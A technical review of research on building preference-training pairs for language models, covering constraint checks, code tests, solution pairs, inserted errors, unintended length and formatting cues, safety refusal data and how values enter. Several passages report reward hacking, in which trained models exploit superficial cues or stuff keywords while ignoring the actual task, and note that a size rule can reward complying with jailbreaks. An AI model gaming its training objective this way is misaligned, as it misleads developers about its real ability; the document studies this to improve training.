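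A developer could get more pairs by accepting chosen answers that meet only some of the constraints, but *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a risk. If the chosen answer meets constraints A, B, C and D while the rejected one meets D, E and F, the student may learn to avoid E and F. The paper's remedy is to reverse each constraint in the prompt that the chosen answer breaks. For example, the 21-word answer about leaves would fully comply with a prompt that asks for more than 15 words. Partial compliance may also explain why DPO with constraint-breaking rejected answers did worse than SFT in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). The paper notes that such rejected answers can still meet part of the request, but it draws no firm conclusion.

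Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, also rewrite the prompt. They change one constraint to create a second prompt, then use answers to both. In the leaves example, "at most 15 words" might become "between 10 and 25 words". The four-word answer is then acceptable only under the old prompt, the 21-word answer only under the new one, and the 15-word answer under both. The first two answers are each chosen under one prompt and rejected under the other, so a student can't do well by always preferring short answers and has to take account of the limit.

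After DPO on 12,000 pairs of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint on 90.7 percent of the IFEval test prompts, up from 71.2 percent. Ordinary pairs of passing and failing answers raised the figure only to 75.7 percent. The large model DeepSeek V3.1 wrote both answers in Li and colleagues' own pairs, but in the ordinary pairs it wrote only the chosen answers and Qwen wrote the rejected ones, so Qwen also learned the difference between the two models. The gain from Li and colleagues' pairs was much smaller on IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of less familiar constraints, where the score rose from 26.5 to 32.0. Most of what Qwen learned seems specific to the kinds of constraint it trained on.

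Li and colleagues also compared labels from programs with labels from a judge model. A language model writes a separate program for each constraint, and they keep the program if it gets at least five of six test cases right. They checked the programs and the judge against IFEval's official programs on 108 answers, then trained a student model on pairs from each.

| | Program for each constraint | Judge model |
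|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 81 answers that met every constraint | 66 | 52 |
| Accepted, of 27 answers that broke one | 0 | 4 |
| Student's IFEval score | 85.4 | 80.8 |

Both methods rejected many good answers. Of the 52 answers that the judge failed, 29 had met every constraint, as had 15 of the 42 that the programs failed. A developer who used these failures as rejected answers would often teach the student not to do what the user asked. The test had only 108 prompts, so the difference between the two students comes to about five prompts. That difference favours the programs but is weak evidence of how large their advantage is.

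The choice of prompts and answers also matters. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, generated 48,000 prompts from combinations of 23 checkable constraints. Pairs with a large contrast between the answers usually worked better than pairs with a small one, though a mixture often worked best. Training on moderately difficult prompts worked better than training on very hard ones, even when the test was hard. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives length control as a typical success of DPO, but people built and labelled its instruction-following pairs by hand.

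### When the constraint crowds out the task

A program that can label pairs can also score answers during reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the student writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their scores. Both methods used the same prompts and checking programs. Starting from Tülu 3's SFT model, DPO reached 76.9 on IFEval and GRPO reached 85.8. Starting from the version that had already been preference-tuned, they reached 79.7 and 89.7. GRPO doesn't need a ready-made pair for every prompt, so it can use the hard prompts that the five models mostly failed.

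It can also put far too much weight on a constraint. In one test, the trained model had to work out what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, in an answer of at least 972 words with certain keywords and several highlighted sections. It ignored the flower shop and repeated the keywords in bold. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Pyatkin and colleagues addressed this by adding a reward model, which raised the reward for a compliant answer if it was also a good response and lowered it otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6 but lost most of the gain in compliance. The IFBench score was 30.0, compared with 44.6 without the reward model and 25.5 before training. DPO is probably less prone to such extremes, because the chosen answers come from ordinary models, which rarely fill a page with keywords. But it can still overshoot, as the experiment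 with bold headings showed.

### Code that passes its tests

For code, the check is to run the program. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, sampled eight programs per problem from the student and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. DPO on these pairs raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct from 10.0 to 11.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and from 10.1 to 11.5 percent on the hard part of BigCodeBench.

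A single label for a whole program is crude because one bad line makes the rest count as rejected. Nechnech and colleagues therefore divided each program into functions and tested them separately. They trained the student with a variant of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and the student scored 12.7 and 12.8 percent on the two benchmarks. The function tests seem to find the faults, since replacing the failed functions with correct versions repaired 74.9 percent of the broken programs, while replacing the same number of passing functions repaired 1.2 percent.

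The researchers then replaced the test results with predictions from GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests and judged whether it would pass. It was right about 94.1 percent of the failing functions but only 52.2 percent of the passing ones. The model trained on these predictions scored about 9.5 percent on the hard part of BigCodeBench, slightly below its score before any training. It solved 14 problems, compared with 19 when trained on the real test results. A bias toward predicting failure does the most harm when functions are labelled one at a time, as they were here. A judge comparing two programs might do better, because the same bias would apply to both.

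Running the code gives a reliable label only if the tests are good, and language models now write many of the tests. In one problem from Nechnech and colleagues, about matching left and right shoes, the only test left after filtering used an empty list, and a wrong function passed it. The researchers estimated how common such gaps were by breaking correct functions, for example by reversing a comparison. The tests caught 92.6 percent of nearly 28,000 altered functions.

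Tests can also be wrong. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) describes a large dataset in which a model wrote ten tests for each solution, and most solutions passed either all or none of them. The paper attributes many of the complete failures to incorrect tests or to code that took too long to run. It suggests that some perfect scores arose because a model tends to treat its own solutions as correct. If the model misreads a problem, its tests may repeat the mistake.

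Labels from bad tests can be worse than no labels. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote several programs for each problem, along with the tests used to pick among them. Picking this way lowered the share of correct programs from 38.6 to 35.0 percent in one setting and from 44.2 to 42.4 percent in another. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) got the opposite result with a model trained to write tests, whose tests picked better programs than a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model did in all four comparisons. Neither experiment trained a student model on the selected programs, but a developer who uses tests to pick the chosen answers in preference pairs faces the same problem.

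### What students learn from correct and incorrect solutions

Pairs that prefer a correct maths solution to an incorrect one are meant to teach correctness. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such pairs teach it. They had Nemotron-4B, a reasoning model, write solutions to 3,500 problems, and paired the solutions in all four possible ways: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Nemotron-8B on each set.

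Before training, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1 percent on maths benchmarks. All four students scored higher, from 71.9 percent when both solutions in each pair were incorrect to 73.0 percent when the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one was incorrect. Even the student trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones improved, though it should have got worse if the pairs had mainly taught correctness.

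Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness plays a part but that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. This experiment gives only weak support for the second claim. When the same model wrote two correct solutions, the choice between them was apparently random, so the better-reasoned one would have been rejected as often as chosen. Training on any of these pairs may have changed something useful, such as the length or layout of the student's solutions. Or the starting score may have been slightly low by chance, which would make all four students seem to improve. Comparing the students with each other avoids that problem, and the best and worst arrangements differ by only 1.1 points.

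The effect may be small partly because a student can learn to recognise a 15-word answer from the text alone, but more or less has to solve the problem to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. Nemotron-8B was also already good at maths, so it had less room to improve. On science questions, the two students whose rejected solutions were incorrect scored 57.1 and 57.3 percent, and the two whose rejected solutions were correct scored 56.6 and 56.7 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning carries over to new subjects slightly better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

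They also compared checked pairs with unchecked ones. In the checked pairs, the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect, and both came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. A program had checked most of these solutions, and a Llama model had judged the rest. In the unchecked pairs, the chosen solution came from s1-7B and the rejected one from the smaller s1-3B. Training on either set of pairs improved Nemotron-8B's maths by a similar amount, as the delta learning hypothesis would suggest. SFT on the chosen solutions alone helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but hurt when they came from s1-7B.

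The check may still have been useful. When only one solution was correct, the size rule probably ranked it first more often than not, as it did in Sun and colleagues' pairs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions in each checked pair, so they may differ little apart from the mistake. The unchecked pairs have less accurate labels but a wider quality gap, and these two effects could cancel out.

Lee and colleagues measured that gap by having a judge model rate solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities. s1-3B wrote all the rejected solutions. The gap in how well each step followed from the last was 0.96 points when s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions and 2.08 when Nemotron-49B wrote them. Using a stronger model to write the chosen solutions hardly changed the student's maths scores but improved its science and coding. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps did about as well as training on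 all 16,500. Selecting pairs by their rating gaps makes the dataset partly AI-judged, even though the judge doesn't decide which solution in each pair is the chosen one.

### Errors inserted into good answers

A developer can make a preference pair by adding errors to a good answer. Meta made some of Llama 3's image data this way. It used a language model to introduce subtle mistakes into good answers about pictures, such as a different object or a faulty calculation, and used the damaged versions as the rejected answers. Because the two versions have nearly the same length, layout and wording, a model trained on them learns much less about style than it would from a pair written by two different models.

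In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to maths. They first found that about 75 percent of Qwen2-7B's errors were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. They then had the student model insert errors of these kinds into one of its own correct solutions, changing around ten tokens in a step. When two texts are nearly identical, lowering the probability of the damaged step in DPO can also lower that of the correct one. The researchers therefore added an SFT term that applies whenever the correct text becomes less likely than it was at the start of training.

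Training on these pairs, along with ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 52.2 to 59.9 percent on MATH and from 85.4 to 88.4 percent on GSM8K. Step-DPO, an earlier method that uses GPT-4 to annotate data, reached 55.8 percent on MATH and 88.5 percent on GSM8K with the same model.

The rule assumes that every edit makes the answer worse. Xu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol will break a solution, and they don't check whether the edited steps are wrong. But swapping the numbers in "3 + 4" gives "4 + 3", which is still correct, and training would then teach the model to avoid a correct step.

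The inserted errors also have to resemble the student's own. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 difficult problems, the method did not change the score of either large model that Xu and colleagues tried. Qwen2-72B still solved four problems and Llama-3.1-70B still solved seven. The researchers argue that models fail these problems for reasons other than small slips. That is plausible, since a student that chooses the wrong approach will learn little from pairs in which the approach is always right. However, a test of 30 problems could easily miss a small improvement.

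### Small improvements to weak answers

Edits can also produce the chosen answer instead of the rejected one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced CLAIR, a method in which a stronger model revises the student's answer, changing as little as possible. CLAIR is only partly rule-constructed. A rule always makes the revision the chosen answer, but the stronger model determines what counts as an improvement, much as a judge would.

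In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three, but also added an unnecessary remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A student model trained on this pair would learn to add such remarks as well as to count correctly.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They measured the similarity of the two answers in a pair by the share of the pair's tokens that appear in both. The table also shows how much each dataset improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is a loss that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO controls only the difference between them.

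| Pairs | Shared tokens | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the student's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Two answers by the student, AI-judged | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Two answers by other models, AI-judged | 18% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the student's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

CLAIR had the best result overall, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, the judged pairs of student answers did much better than CLAIR on this version of the benchmark and slightly better on the August one. They also led on AlpacaEval 2, with a best gain of 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for CLAIR. Each MixEval-Hard figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

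Turning an answer into its revision took 1,108 single-character changes on average, compared with 1,258 for turning one of the student's answers into another. Sampling two answers from one model gives pairs that are nearly as similar, without a reviser.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers both for CLAIR and for the pairs in the last row, but DPO on the last row's pairs made the student worse at every checkpoint. The chosen answers were still useful, since SFT on them raised the score by 2.45 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame the many irrelevant differences between GPT-4 Turbo's answers and the student's. Geng and colleagues got better results with a similar rule, but other models wrote both of their answers. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' pairs, the student wrote every rejected answer, so DPO may have discouraged its normal way of writing, including the good parts. A revision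 keeps some of the student's wording in the chosen answer, which may offer some protection.

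## Unintended cues that reveal which answer was chosen

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blamed their worst result on irrelevant differences between GPT-4 Turbo's answers and the student's. A difference like this becomes an unintended cue when it predicts which answer was chosen, because a student can lower its training loss by learning it.

### How well one cue predicts the label

The formula from Curci and colleagues measures how useful a single cue is. Suppose the larger of two models uses bold text in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, and the size rule always marks the larger model's answer as chosen. Someone who sees only whether each answer contains bold text picks the one with bold text, and flips a coin if both or neither have it.

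Only the chosen answer has bold text in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of pairs, and there the guess is right. Only the rejected answer has it in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent, and there the guess is wrong. The other 38 percent are ties, and the coin gets half of them right. The total is 56 + 19 = 75 percent. With rates $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the chosen and rejected sources, the same sum gives

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

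If the rejected source uses the feature more often, the guesser picks the answer without it, so the general formula uses the absolute difference $|p_c - p_r|$. The result doesn't require Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two models write independently. Accuracy depends only on the difference between the 56 and the 6 percent, which always equals the difference between the two rates.

More pairs from the same two models only make the cue more dependable. The guesser might get from about 66 to 84 right in 100 pairs, but in 100,000 pairs the success rate will be within about 0.3 percentage points of 75 percent.

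An average over a whole dataset can also hide cues. Suppose the larger model uses a certain layout in 90 percent of its maths answers and 10 percent of its chat answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If half the prompts are maths, both models use the layout half the time overall, and the formula gives 50 percent. Within each subject, it gives 90 percent. A student can easily tell a maths problem from a chat. Cues can also be combined. If three unrelated cues each point to the right answer 75 percent of the time, going with the majority is right 84 percent of the time.

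A judged pool weakens a cue even when it doesn't completely remove the gap between chosen and rejected responses. If the model with 80 percent bold text wins only 60 percent of its comparisons with the other model, the average gap shrinks from 50 points to 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, and the cue's accuracy falls to 55 percent.

### Length and formatting in real pairs

To measure such cues, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset of OLMo 2 1B, in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts, had five fixed pairs of models answer them, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. The chosen answer is longer in 55 percent of the original judged pairs. It is longer in 82 percent of pairs when Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, with a median difference of 510 characters, and in 87 percent when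 Gemma 2 27B was paired with Gemma 2 9B.

Length does not reveal the chosen answer in two pairs of OLMo 2 models. The larger model's answer is longer in 48 percent of cases for 7B over 1B and 44 percent for 32B over 1B. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K problems, using eleven features that exclude length, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final result. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using only these features.

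The researchers report the classifier's performance as AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly picked chosen answer higher than a randomly picked rejected one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. The classifier reached 83 percent on one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100 percent on a pair of models selected to show how extreme the problem can become. The researchers did not run the test on the judged data, so these figures don't show how much a judge would have reduced the cue.

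Some of these features may also be legitimate reasons to prefer an answer. Curci and colleagues argue that if a task required a marker, both answers would contain it, but a small model may forget a required format more often than a large one. When it does, the marker shows which answer followed the instructions.

### What the cues cost

Training on the judged pairs raised the scores of the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B by an average of 4.80 points across four benchmarks. Training on the five single-pair datasets lowered them by an average of 0.14 points, with results ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. Curci and colleagues also trained six released chat models from other families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All six did better with the judged data than with the pairs that prefer Qwen3 4B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's, and the Qwen3 pairs left three of the six worse than before training.

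During training, students ranked the single-pair answers correctly more often than the judged ones, a difference of about 27 percent. Curci and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, in which the student improves on the training objective but not on the tasks. The single-pair datasets also needed much lower learning rates, and at higher rates some students fell below their starting scores. Both observations are consistent with students learning cues. However, any label that follows directly from the source is easier to fit than a judge's verdict, whether or not fitting it does harm.

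Length does not explain the results well. The four chat models trained on all five single pairs gained an average of 0.7 points from the two OLMo 2 pairs, which have no length cue, and 0.1 from the two Qwen3 pairs. But they gained 0.5 from the Gemma pair, which has the strongest length cue. OLMo 2 1B did worst with the OLMo 2 pairs. The rejected answers in those pairs came from its own finished version, so training may have discouraged its normal way of writing.

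If the problem is having only two sources, adding more should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, they mixed seven of the models from the single pairs and always chose the larger models' answers. In the other, they grouped nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the answer from the higher tier. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks.

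| Student | Single pairs (average of five) | Seven generators, no judge | Nine generators, no judge | Judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators closed between 16 and 39 percent of the gap to the judged data for three students and none of it for Mistral. Most of that gain came from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, on which Qwen1.5 4B improved by 9.11 points. Without IFEval, two students did slightly better with nine generators than with single pairs, and two did worse. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to set the tiers, so the chosen answers came from models that follow instructions well. The improvement may be due as much to the choice of those models as to the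 variety of generators.

The seven-generator mixture is a cleaner test, because nearly the same models wrote the answers in the single pairs. It helped three of the four students, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Variety therefore seems to help, but by far less than the full difference between single pairs and judged data.

### Why Geng and colleagues found no such gap

Geng and colleagues used responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, and two students trained on these pairs did as well as with judged data. One of those students, OLMo 2 7B, is a larger relative of the student that gained nothing from single pairs in the later study, but the two studies differ in several ways.

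| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | SFT versions of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B | SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, and six chat models |
| Prompts | Preference prompts of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 | Preference prompts of OLMo 2 1B |
| Generators | Best results from Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Five pairs from Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
| Length | Chosen answers average 709 tokens, rejected ones 777 | Chosen answer longer in 44 to 87 percent of pairs |
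| Training | Batches of 32, up to 264,806 pairs, best of five random seeds | 1,000 batches of 128 |

The loss function does not explain the difference, since both groups used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, and tried the same values of $\beta$. Both also tuned the learning rate, although Geng and colleagues tuned more settings, including the number of pairs.

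The length figures measure different things, which weakens them as an explanation. A few very long answers from Geng and colleagues' smaller models could have raised the average length of rejected answers, even if the chosen answer was longer in a typical pair. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the length limit, which also removed some of the most obvious failures from the rejected answers, and a student model can learn something useful from such failures.

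Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment, in which GPT-4o reversed 19.5 percent of the size rule's labels, gives indirect evidence about whether cues to the source hurt training. If the reversals were unrelated to bold text, a bold-text cue that matched 75 percent of the size rule's labels would match about 65 percent of GPT-4o's. Yet the student trained on GPT-4o's labels did no better on average than the student trained on the size rule's labels. Such cues were therefore probably not hurting the size-rule student, unless GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers replaced them in the new labels.

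The choice of generators can't be the whole explanation either. Pairs that prefer Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's worked about as well as the best judged pairs for OLMo 3's 7B student, but in Curci and colleagues' experiments, pairs from the same two models raised OLMo 2 1B's score by only 0.67 points.

That leaves the student and the prompts. Curci and colleagues' chat models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gained at most 1.8 points even from judged data, so they had little room to show a benefit. OLMo 2 1B had plenty of room to improve but gained almost nothing from single pairs. Perhaps a small student relies more on superficial cues because it has more trouble recognising the better answer, but neither study tested this. One test would be to train OLMo 2 1B and 7B on the same single-pair and judged datasets.

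### Safety training

Cues seem to matter more when teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six students with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all of which had already been through SFT on general and safety data. They ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with a different source of answers each time. They then gave each student 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a reply got the worst rating, so lower is better.

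| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What orders the pair | Average of six students | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Student's own | Source rule | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger open model's | Student's own | Source rule | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | Source rule | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
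| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | The dataset's other answer | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Student's own best | Student's own worst | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Marking an outside answer as chosen and the student's own as rejected gave by far the worst results, even when the outside answer came from GPT-4o. The chosen answers alone can't explain this. The two rows with human-preferred answers use the same chosen answers, but replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the student's own raised the failure rate from 26 to 57 percent.

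It is less certain that the student's own answers do better than the pool of eleven models. On a cruder measure, which looks for standard refusal phrases, the pool has 36 percent failures and the student's own answers have 54 percent. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, because a student can refuse without using any of those phrases. The three source rules do worst on both measures.

On general prompts, each student's average score over five benchmarks varied by no more than about two points with the choice of data. All five are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense or truthfulness, so they would not measure most of the gains in instruction following that Curci and colleagues saw. Some individual scores varied more than the averages. With GPT-4o's answers as chosen, one Mistral model scored 37 on MMLU and 50 on TruthfulQA, compared with 43 and 39 after training on its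 own ranked answers.

Wang and colleagues blame superficial cues that reveal which answer was chosen. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate them from the rejected answers with hardly any overlap. When the chosen and rejected answers both came from the student's own ranked answers, they overlapped much more and the loss fell slowly.

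Wrong labels may also be part of the problem. The students had already learned something about safety, so some of their own answers must have been proper refusals. A source rule still marks those as rejected and trains the student away from them. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found the same flaw in pairs meant to help a model recall facts. The pairs favored a reference answer over the student's own, but about two thirds of the student's answers agreed with the reference on the facts. Training on these pairs did not improve accuracy.

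Across all their students and datasets, Wang and colleagues found the fewest failures when the classifier could separate the answers moderately well. They suggest that very easy separation encourages shortcuts and very poor separation means the signal is too weak. This has a weakness as a guide for building datasets, because what matters is which features the classifier uses. It can succeed because of a difference the developer wants to teach, such as refusing or helping with a harmful request, and a perfect word-limit check would also produce perfectly separable answers.

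### Does the source predict the label?

The number of generators matters less than whether someone who knew which model wrote each answer could guess which answer was chosen. Curci and colleagues recommend more generators and the title *More is Less* suggests the opposite, but their results conflict less than that. In the safety experiments, the worst datasets were those in which the student's answer was always rejected in favor of one from an outside source. Datasets built from pools of six or eleven models, with a reward model picking the winners, did much better.

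This question applies to human-judged pairs too. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset of 1,625 comparisons in which people watched a video clip and picked the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. The two descriptions in each pair came from different models, out of seven in total. The models' win rates ranged from 32 to 79 percent. Always picking the description from the model with the higher win rate, without reading either one, matched the human label on 66 percent of pairs.

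A student isn't given the models' names, but it may be able to infer them from the text. A classifier using word counts identified which of the seven models had written a description 99.5 percent of the time. Judge models trained on the human labels scored 66.5 to 67.2 on a measure of accuracy, barely above the 65.8 of a classifier given only the length and source of each description. When people had preferred the model that usually loses, the trained judges still chose the usual winner 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the judge. So human labels can also teach a model to recognise sources.

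The table applies the same test to several datasets.

| Pairs | How often the source alone gives the label |
|---|---|
| Two fixed models under the size rule (Geng and colleagues, Curci and colleagues) | 100% |
| Seven or nine ranked generators without a judge (Curci and colleagues) | 100% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the student's (Wang and colleagues) | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, relabelled by GPT-4o (Geng and colleagues) | 80.5% |
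| Emotion descriptions judged by people (Yang and colleagues) | 66% |
| Two answers by the student, ranked by a reward model (Wang and colleagues) | 50% |

The second row may explain why nine generators recovered so little. Their ranking was fixed, so the source still determined the label every time. The student could use this shortcut, though it was harder to learn because it required recognising the styles of nine models instead of two.

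A high figure is a reason for concern but does not prove harm. Geng and colleagues' student models and OLMo 3 improved a great deal on pairs in which the source of an answer always revealed its label, presumably because the larger model was better in ways that the benchmarks measure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the source can also predict human labels because one model does write better answers. A developer therefore also needs to know how often the two answers differ in the quality the training is meant to teach. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, only about a third of the pairs differed in that quality.

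### Remedies

Matching the lengths of the two answers is the simplest remedy, and it worked for OLMo 3's developers when they wanted shorter answers. But it does little about the many other features that reveal an answer's source. When Wang and colleagues matched the average lengths of the human-preferred answers and the student's own, one student's failure rate went from 51 to 49 percent. The rate was 60 percent with stray formatting removed and 53 percent with only pairs of equally relevant answers kept. With 100 test requests, any of these changes could be due to chance. In Yang and colleagues' data, the rule based on win rates was almost as accurate when tested only on descriptions of similar length.

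Pooling generators works better if the developer also balances the winners, as Yang and colleagues recommend. Suppose model A beats model B in 70 of 100 comparisons. Dropping 40 of A's wins removes 40 percent of the data but leaves each model with 30 wins, so the source no longer predicts the label. If the judge decided by accuracy, accuracy still predicts the winner in the remaining pairs. Balancing can't be used with a plain source rule, because one model never wins and every pair would be removed.

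Taking both answers from one model, with the same prompt, removes differences between sources. This method had the lowest failure rate in the safety experiments, as rated by GPT-4o. The answers were on-policy, which may explain some of the benefit, and no comparison separates the two effects. A rule that ranks answers by source can't order these pairs, and a judge's preference for length or layout still affects the labels. The training pairs also contain no answer better than the best the student can write.

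Yamamoto and Kawahara's method keeps the reference answers but uses a judge model to find pairs that differ only in style. It reverses the labels of those pairs and gives them a weight that cancels the style signal. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a factual difference, the weight is $p/(1-p)$. For example, if two of five pairs differ factually and three differ only in style, the weight is 2/3. The net push towards the reference style is then 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, while the two factual differences still count in full.

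This cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is about the same in every pair. Even so, it was enough to make previously unhelpful pairs helpful. On a benchmark of facts that change over time, the trained model answered 98.2 percent of questions correctly, giving the old or new fact depending on the period in the question. Because the judge decides which labels to reverse, the pairs are partly AI-judged.

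A related remedy, tie training, adds new pairs whose answers are equally good but differ in the cue, and labels them at random. If the student's DPO loss depends on a margin $m$ between the two answers, its average loss on such a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(m) + \ln \sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss is smallest, at 0.693, when $m = 0$ and the student has no preference. A student that favours the cue by a margin of 2 has an average loss of 1.127, so training pushes the margin back towards 0.

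A model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore first trained a model on the ordinary pairs and picked the ties on which it showed the strongest preference. It then trained a new model on the ordinary pairs and these ties. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were associated with the better hotel in training and with the worse one in the test. The model was right 92.1 percent of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6 percent with 500 random ones.

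In a second experiment, the safer of two answers usually had more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test data. The same number of selected ties gave 68.4 percent, and random ties gave 59.3 percent. Moya and colleagues could make exact ties because they knew the cues and could swap a hotel's details or delete an emoji without changing anything important. It is much harder to rewrite a large model's answer in a small model's style while keeping it equally good. They leave open how to build reliable ties for ordinary preference data.

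## Which values each kind of data carries

A model can learn values from preference pairs whether or not anyone chose those values. Most developers would call a preference for emojis an accident of the data. A tendency to decline political questions, or to take one side on them, is harder to classify because some people want it and others object.

### Where values enter

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides building a preference dataset into three steps: choosing prompts, generating answers with models, and labeling the preferred answer. Values can enter at each step.

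For human-judged pairs, the developer chooses the raters and decides what they should weigh. Nvidia's guidelines put overall helpfulness ahead of correctness, while Anthropic let crowdworkers follow their own intuition. For AI-judged pairs, values come from the judge's instructions and from its earlier training, which the person writing the instructions usually can't inspect. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) precisely defines bias in AI labels as any departure from the probabilities with which people would prefer each answer, but it doesn't specify which people.

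The choice of generators limits what raters can vote on. Movva and colleagues compare two human-judged datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. For PRISM, 21 models answered independently, and their answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with a subject like abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one model was told to write four answers with diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they bring up environmental issues. If the answers treat the environment the same way, a rater cannot vote for or against environmentalism.

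Under a source rule, the choice of generators also determines which model's responses are preferred. The prompts affect which differences between the models appear in the data, since a difference in how two models answer questions about immigration will rarely show in their answers to maths problems. But harmless prompts don't always keep unwanted traits out, because OLMo 3's pairs passed on sycophancy even though none contained openly sycophantic responses.

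### Is "prefer the larger model" neutral?

The size rule can produce a political reward even though it doesn't mention politics and nobody who applies it has to judge any answer. In this invented example, two models differ only in how they answer questions about immigration. The last column applies the formula for source rules, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two percentages.

| Stance of the answer | Larger model | Smaller model | Reward |
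|---|---|---|---|
| Supports immigration | 50% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Neutral | 40% | 50% | −0.22 |
| Opposes immigration | 10% | 25% | −0.92 |

If the student starts with the smaller model's stances and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal student under the formula supports immigration in 74 percent of its answers, far more often than the larger model does. The same arithmetic applies to refusals and tone. If the larger model refuses more often, the rule rewards refusing. If the larger model is easier to jailbreak, as Qwen 2.5 3B was, the rule rewards complying with jailbreaks.

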